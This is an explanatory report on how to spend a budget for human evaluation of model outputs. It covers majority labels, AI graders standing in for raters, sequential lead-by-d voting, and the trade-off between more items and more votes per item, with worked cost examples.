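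In a related check, Chang and colleagues replaced one of the three human votes with their constructed label and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha for the panel. On the pairs that survived filtering, alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.496, which they take as a sign that the label was more consistent than an individual evaluator. But the filter had kept only pairs on which the AI judges agreed with the label. On all 150 pairs, alpha rose only from 0.350 to 0.372, so the label agreed with the other two votes about as well as the human vote it replaced.

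An AI grader can easily pass a replacement test when people barely agree with one another. In the seven political science studies with the least human agreement, agreement among people was only 0.28, while agreement between people and nearly all the models was 0.29 to 0.44. Passing the test there would not show that either the grader or the people were measuring the intended concept. A grader could also pass by sharing the evaluators' mistakes.

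On subjective questions, a grader can pass because it never takes the minority side. If opinion divides 60–40, a grader that always gives the more popular answer matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, whereas two random people match only 52% of the time. But replacing one person on a three-person panel with that grader makes minority views less likely to appear or win. A view that one person in five holds wins 10.4% of votes among three randomly chosen people, but only 4% when the grader replaces one of them, because both remaining people have to hold it. The share of items on which anyone expresses the view falls from 49% to 36%.

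### When a majority label is good enough

Majority labels are easy to calculate and explain, work with three votes per item, and allow comparison with the many earlier results that used them. The alternatives require more votes, a new evaluation form or a longer report, and a team choosing between two graders may not need any of these.

Majority labels also often rank graders correctly. Under the agreement formula, a more accurate grader always scores higher as long as the majority labels are right more than half the time and the graders' errors are independent of the panel's. The score understates accuracy in a predictable way, so the earlier correction for failure rates works here too. If a team knows its majority labels are right 89.6% of the time, 82% agreement implies an accuracy of (0.82 − 0.104) / (0.896 − 0.104), or about 90%. Shared errors undermine both the ranking and the correction,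 so the team should check by hand a sample of items on which the grader and the majority disagree, and also some on which they agree, since shared errors can only be found there.

Many systems must make a yes/no decision even when informed people disagree. A chatbot's safety filter, for example, must either show or block a reply that divides them 60–40. Majority vote is one defensible rule for such cases, and a grader that will apply it should be tested against majority labels. If the filter should instead block anything a substantial minority finds harmful, the reference labels should follow that rule, because a grader that perfectly matched the majority would let through replies that only a minority found harmful.

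## Simulations and cost models: how many evaluators to pay for

A team with a fixed budget can buy more votes on each output or spread its votes over more outputs. It can also pay for another vote on an output only when the earlier ones leave it in doubt.

### Stopping when one answer leads

If evaluators are independently right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, the first two disagree on 32% of items (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A third vote can affect the majority only on those items, so requesting it only then lowers the average from 3 votes per item to 2.32 and keeps accuracy at 89.6%.

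The team could also keep asking until one answer leads by two votes, as TRIVIA+ did, up to a limit of six votes. In each pair of votes, both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. Otherwise they cancel out and the count is tied again. The final label is therefore right with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94.1%, and the average number of votes is 2/0.68, or 2.94. A fixed panel of five is right 94.2% of the time, but it needs 3.63 votes on average even if it stops as soon as three members agree.

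Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, give formulas for any required lead *d*. They use the odds that a single vote is right, *φ* = *p*/(1 − *p*):

accuracy = *φ*^*d* / (1 + *φ*^*d*)

average votes = *d* × (*φ* + 1)/(*φ* − 1) × (*φ*^*d* − 1)/(*φ*^*d* + 1)

The first formula restates List's rule about margins. At *p* = 0.8 the odds of a correct vote are 4 to 1, so requiring a lead of three gives 98.5% accuracy with an average of 4.85 votes. A fixed panel would need nine to eleven members to be as accurate. Stopping at a fixed lead is a form of Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. If votes are independent and *p* is known, no other stopping rule reaches the same error rates with fewer votes on average.

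The lead-by-two rule saves money by using fewer votes on easy items. In the earlier example, evaluators were right 95% of the time on the easier half of the items and 65% on the harder half. The rule would use an average of 2.2 votes on an easier item and 3.7 on a harder one. Labels settled 2–0 would be right 91% of the time and labels settled 3–1 only 83%, because harder items tend to need more votes. A team using the rule should therefore keep the vote counts along with the labels.

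To check the formulas, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis used a dataset of 108 bird images, each with labels from 39 crowdworkers who were right 63.6% of the time on average. For each rule, they ran the voting process 1,000 times per image, drawing each vote at random from the image's 39 labels.

| Rule | Correct labels | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three, stopping once decided | 68.3% | 2.40 |
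| Majority of five, stopping once decided | 70.8% | 3.86 |
| Lead of two | 70.8% | 3.41 |
| Majority of seven, stopping once decided | 72.3% | 5.32 |
| Lead of three | 73.9% | 6.50 |

The lead-by-two rule matched the panel of five with 12% fewer votes. The formulas also predicted accuracy and cost closely for individual images, but the researchers describe this as mainly a consistency check. Drawing each vote at random and putting it back before the next draw makes the votes independent, as the formulas assume.

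On some of these images, most workers chose the wrong label, so a stricter rule costs more and is less accurate. For an image that only 36% of workers labelled correctly, the formulas give 24% accuracy with an average of 3.7 votes if the rule requires a lead of two, and 3% accuracy with an average of 20 votes if it requires a lead of six.

Shared errors do similar damage. In a separate test with *p* = 0.75 and a required lead of three, accuracy fell from an expected 96.4% to 88.4% when each simulated vote had a 30% chance of copying the one before. Voting also ended sooner, so a team would have seen quick agreement and a lower bill. Differences in skill between workers hardly mattered, as long as each vote came from a randomly chosen worker.

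### Paying more for better evaluators

The same formulas can show whether a more accurate evaluator is worth a higher price. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis applied them to a bank whose staff review alerts about possible money laundering. Senior investigators were right 84.0% of the time, compared with 74.7% for junior investigators, and cost about 1.5 times as much per vote.

To reach 98% accuracy, the juniors need a lead of four votes, which takes 7.89 votes per alert. The seniors need a lead of three, which takes 4.35. If a junior vote costs one unit and a senior vote costs 1.5, the seniors cost 6.53 units per alert, 17% less than the juniors' 7.89. By the researchers' formula, seniors are worth hiring at up to about 2.1 times the junior rate.

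The result depends on the target accuracy. If the bank accepted 96.3%, juniors with a lead of three would cost only 5.62 units. The calculation also assumes that investigators make errors independently, which may not be true of people with the same employer and training.

### Items that never settle

The lead-by-two rule works badly when opinion is evenly divided. Each pair of votes has a 50% chance of cancelling out, so the rule takes four votes on average, and it is equally likely to return either label. Requiring a lead of *d* raises the average to *d*² votes, or 25 for a lead of five, but both labels remain equally likely.

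A team that uses the rule on subjective labels therefore spends the most on items with the least meaningful labels. It also can't tell which items those are, because half of the evenly divided items stop at 2–0 and look unanimous. Only one in eight is still level after six votes, compared with one in thirty when there is a correct answer and *p* = 0.8. Fixing the number of votes in advance is better for questions of opinion.

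### More items or more votes per item

Often a team doesn't need a good label for every output. It wants an average, such as the share of a model's replies that people find acceptable. Let *N* be the number of items and *K* the number of evaluators per item. As in the derivation of the Spearman–Brown formula, *V* is the variation between items and *E* is the variation between evaluators judging the same item. If every vote comes from a different person, then:

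variance of the average = *V*/*N* + *E*/(*N* × *K*) = (*K* × *V* + *E*) / (*N* × *K*)

With the total number of votes, *N* × *K*, held fixed, only the numerator of the last fraction can change, and it grows with *K*, so one vote per reply gives the most precise estimate. A vote on a new reply reduces both kinds of noise, while a second vote on the same reply reduces only the noise from evaluators.

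The difference is modest for small panels. If opinion is spread uniformly, as in the earlier examples, and there are 3,000 votes in total, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points with one vote per item, 1.2 with three and 1.8 with ten.

Items can be expensive too. Somebody may have to write each prompt or set up the software that an AI agent will work on. If preparing an item costs *c* times as much as one judgment, the best number of evaluators is about:

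*K* = √(*c* × *E*/*V*)

When opinion is uniformly spread, *E* is twice *V*. One evaluator per item is then best if preparing an item costs no more than one judgment. Three are best if preparing it costs three to six times as much as one judgment. Reading time doesn't count towards *c*, because the team pays for it again with every vote.

### What more items cannot repair

Checking more outputs reduces random variation but not systematic error. If 5% of outputs are faulty and evaluators are right 80% of the time, using one evaluator per output would result in 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of them being labeled faulty, on average. With 3,000 outputs, the standard error is under one percentage point, but the estimate is still about 18 points too high.

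| Rule | Outputs judged with 3,000 votes | Measured fault rate (true rate 5%) | Corrected rate if *p* is really 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 3,000 | 23.0% | 8.0% |
| Majority of three, third vote only if needed | about 1,290 | 14.4% | 7.3% |
| Lead of two | about 1,020 | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Lead of three | about 620 | 6.4% | 5.6% |

If the team knows that *p* is 0.8, the correction from the discussion of decision rules recovers the true rate of 5% from any of these measured rates. The last column shows the corrected rate if the team assumes 0.8 but the evaluators are right only 78% of the time. With one vote per output, this small error raises the estimate from 5% to 8%. With more votes, the estimate depends less on knowing exactly how accurate the evaluators are.

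The bias matters less for comparing two models, because it pulls both results in the same direction. Suppose the models' true fault rates are 50% and 45%, and the team has 3,000 votes for each. With one vote per output, the measured gap shrinks to 3.0 points, which is 2.3 times its standard error. With three votes on each of 1,000 outputs, the gap is 4.0 points but only 1.8 times its standard error. Single votes therefore give a better chance of telling which model is ahead, even though they estimate both fault rates less accurately. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner and Hardt's proof of a similar result, which holds under particular assumptions about yes/no comparisons and for sufficiently large budgets.

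### Simulations that favour more items

The most direct test with real ratings comes from machine translation. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of passages translated from English into German and Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in the output of 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese, and a formula turned the marks into scores. Three translators rated each document.

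The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured how often a second study would rank systems in the same order when the first had found a significant difference between them. For the same number of ratings, judging each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than judging half as many documents twice.

The German rankings were also roughly twice as stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document as when translations were assigned freely. A strict translator then marks down all the systems on that document alike. This arrangement requires no extra votes.

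Riley and colleagues limit their advice to ranking systems against each other and warn that it may not apply to evaluators with less expertise. They also cite a 2015 study of crowdworkers that concluded an accurate score for a single passage takes at least 15 ratings. This is compatible with their advice because errors on individual passages largely average out over a whole test set.

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) tests giving more evaluations to the models that are ahead. In simulations based on past translation contests, this led to fewer mistakes at the top of the ranking than splitting the evaluations evenly.

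Spreading votes out can also help when predicting how people will vote. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on collections of emotional speech and dialogue. Spreading the budget across items did better than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings, and significantly better in 14. On IEMOCAP, the emotional-speech collection described earlier, the first extra vote on an utterance reduced the prediction error (measured as log loss) by 0.58 and the second by 0.22.

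### Simulations that favour more evaluators

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It reports that about 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough to compare two models reliably, usually with more than ten ratings per item.

Their simulator first estimates how answers are distributed in a real dataset. It simulates a group of human raters, a model A that answers exactly as the humans do, and a model B whose answers contain added noise. It draws *K* answers per item from the humans and from each model, and checks whether a statistical test detects that A is better. The researchers looked for the smallest budget that produced a significant result, trying budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of *K* from 1 to 500.

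The best *K* depended on how the models were scored. One score was the share of items on which a model's most common answer matched the humans' most common answer. Another measured how closely the distribution of a model's answers matched the distribution of the humans' answers.

Pandita and colleagues later replaced the learned distributions with ratings drawn directly from the datasets, in the study described earlier that accounted for the same person rating many items. The table compares the two studies for the same nominal amount of noise in model B. Each cell gives the smallest sufficient budget, followed by the *K* that worked best at that budget.

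| Dataset | Majority label, *Forest vs Tree* | Majority label, later study | Spread of opinion, *Forest vs Tree* | Spread of opinion, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (*K* = 1) | 2,500 (*K* = 1) | 1,000 (*K* = 120) | 1,000 (*K* = 20) |
| DICES chatbot safety | 1,000 (*K* = 1) | 5,000 (*K* = 40) | 500 (*K* = 80) | 1,000 (*K* = 100) |
| D3CODE offensive comments | 2,500 (*K* = 2) | 10,000 (*K* = 100) | 1,000 (*K* = 140) | 1,000 (*K* = 100) |

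In both studies, many ratings per item worked best for matching the spread of opinion. For matching the majority label, one or two ratings per item worked best in the first study, while the best number in the later study ranged from 1 to 100. Korn and Welty (2026), two members of the team, had summarised the first study in *Building better AI benchmarks* by saying that comparisons with the majority vote generally call for more items. The later results for DICES and D3CODE do not fit that summary.

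Tracking individual people accounts for only part of the change. The later study did not track them across D3CODE, yet the best *K* for that dataset still rose from 2 to 100. For DICES, 40 ratings per item worked best with or without tracking. The two studies also added noise to model B in different ways, which may matter more. Where tracking made a difference, it usually increased the number of ratings needed. For toxic comments, the budget needed to compare models on the majority label rose from 500 ratings to 2,500. With a smaller difference between the two models, no budget up to 50,000 ratings was enough for DICES.

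The very large values of *K* are somewhat suspect. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only eight comments. For one set of tweets about jobs, the best design in *Forest vs Tree* was 250 ratings with 240 per item, which covers only one tweet. Using so few items can work in the simulator because model B is worse in much the same way on every item. A real model might handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments could easily be too few to show the difference.

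The simulator also partly causes the preference for small *K* when scoring majority labels, because it combines the models' answers as well as the humans'. With 100 answers per item, the noise in model B largely cancels out, and its most common answer is right about as often as model A's. A team that collects one answer from each model would not have this problem.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations with numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. When they scored models by the distance between the average model rating and the average human rating, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, to detect the difference between models. For a fixed number of ratings, using up to 100 raters per item could improve the test. When they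 instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the humans, more items worked better than more raters.

This budget is far above the 1,000 ratings in *Forest vs Tree*, mainly because the simulated models were more alike and the scoring was different. Neither figure is a general minimum. None of these simulations has yet been checked against ratings collected for the purpose. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, July 2026) still listed that check as future work.

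### Why the recommendations differ

Most of the conflict comes from using votes for different purposes. A ranking of systems depends on averages over many items, so noise in single votes matters much less than a narrow choice of items. A comparison with the spread of human opinion needs several votes per item, because one vote gives no information about that spread. Scoring against a majority label falls in between, because with a fixed budget, extra votes make each label more stable but leave fewer labels to average over.

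Three evaluators can still be a sensible compromise. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether an AI grader can stand in for human evaluators. In its simulations, larger panels made the test only slightly better at recognising good AI graders, and panels of three used votes most efficiently.

### Spending 3,000 judgments on a factual check

A team that can afford 3,000 judgments of about two minutes each is paying for about 100 hours of work. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour, and more for specialised skills. The platform usually adds a fee of 42.8% for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. At the recommended minimum, a company would pay about $1,714 and a university about $1,600, or a little over 50 cents per judgment, before any tax on the fee.

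Suppose the team wants to know how often a model's answers contain a factual error. The true rate is 5%, and evaluators are right 80% of the time. To measure the evaluators' accuracy, the team uses 600 judgments on answers that experts have already checked, half of which contain an error. That leaves 2,400 judgments for new answers.

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis mention a variation that suits rare faults. The bank could dismiss an alert as soon as "harmless" leads by one vote, but act on it only once "suspicious" leads by three. The last row of the table applies this uneven rule to the model's answers. The standard errors include uncertainty in the evaluators' measured accuracy.

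| Rule for the 2,400 votes | Answers judged | Faults caught | Standard error of the corrected fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 2,400 | 80% | 3.9 points |
| Majority of three, third vote only if needed | about 1,030 | 90% | 3.0 points |
| Lead of two | about 820 | 94% | 2.1 points |
| Lead of three | about 500 | 98% | 1.3 points |
| Accept on a lead of one, flag on a lead of three | about 1,430 | 75% | 1.0 point |

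One vote per answer now gives the least precise result, although it covers the most answers. Its standard error is 3.9 points, which makes the estimate almost useless when the true rate is 5%. Nearly all of that error comes from not knowing exactly how often evaluators raise false alarms.

The uneven rule is the most precise because most answers are fine and a single "acceptable" vote is enough to pass them. It uses only 1.7 votes per answer and would flag about 70 answers, 77% of them faulty. An expert could recheck all of them, but the rule misses a quarter of the faults. A team that needs to find and fix individual errors should choose the lead of three, or have experts recheck every answer that anyone flags.

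These figures assume independent errors. To test this, the team could spread the 600 judgments over 120 known answers, with five votes each, and see whether the same answers mislead several people. The team could also look for better evaluators. By the bank formula, someone who is right 90% of the time is worth about 2.1 times as much per vote as someone who is right 80%.

### Spending 3,000 judgments on a subjective check

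When evaluators judge whether replies are offensive, there are no known answers to set aside and no errors to correct. How many evaluators to pay for depends on whether the team wants to measure people's average opinion of the model or how they divide on particular replies. The table assumes that opinion is spread uniformly across replies, and its last column is for a reply that divides people 60–40.

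| Design | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error of the vote share for one reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 replies, 1 vote each | 0.9 points | 49 points |
| 1,000 replies, 3 votes each | 1.2 points | 28 points |
| 300 replies, 10 votes each | 1.8 points | 15 points |
| 120 replies, 25 votes each | 2.7 points | 10 points |
| 30 replies, 100 votes each | 5.3 points | 5 points |

Three votes per reply serve neither purpose especially well. A team that wants both kinds of information can split the budget. It could collect one vote on each of 2,000 replies, which gives the average to within about 1.1 points, and 25 votes on each of another 40. The second group would show whether an average of, say, 30% "offensive" votes means that most people object to a few replies or that a minority objects to nearly all of them. The team should choose the 40 replies at random, because replies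 picked for being controversial would exaggerate how divided people are.

Using more evaluators also makes the overall average more accurate. If evaluators' personal rates of calling replies offensive typically differ by 10 points, those differences add about 3.2 points of error to the average with 10 evaluators and 1 point with 100, however many replies each person judges. For the same total pay, each of the 100 could spend an hour judging 20 of the single-vote replies and 10 of the 40 others.
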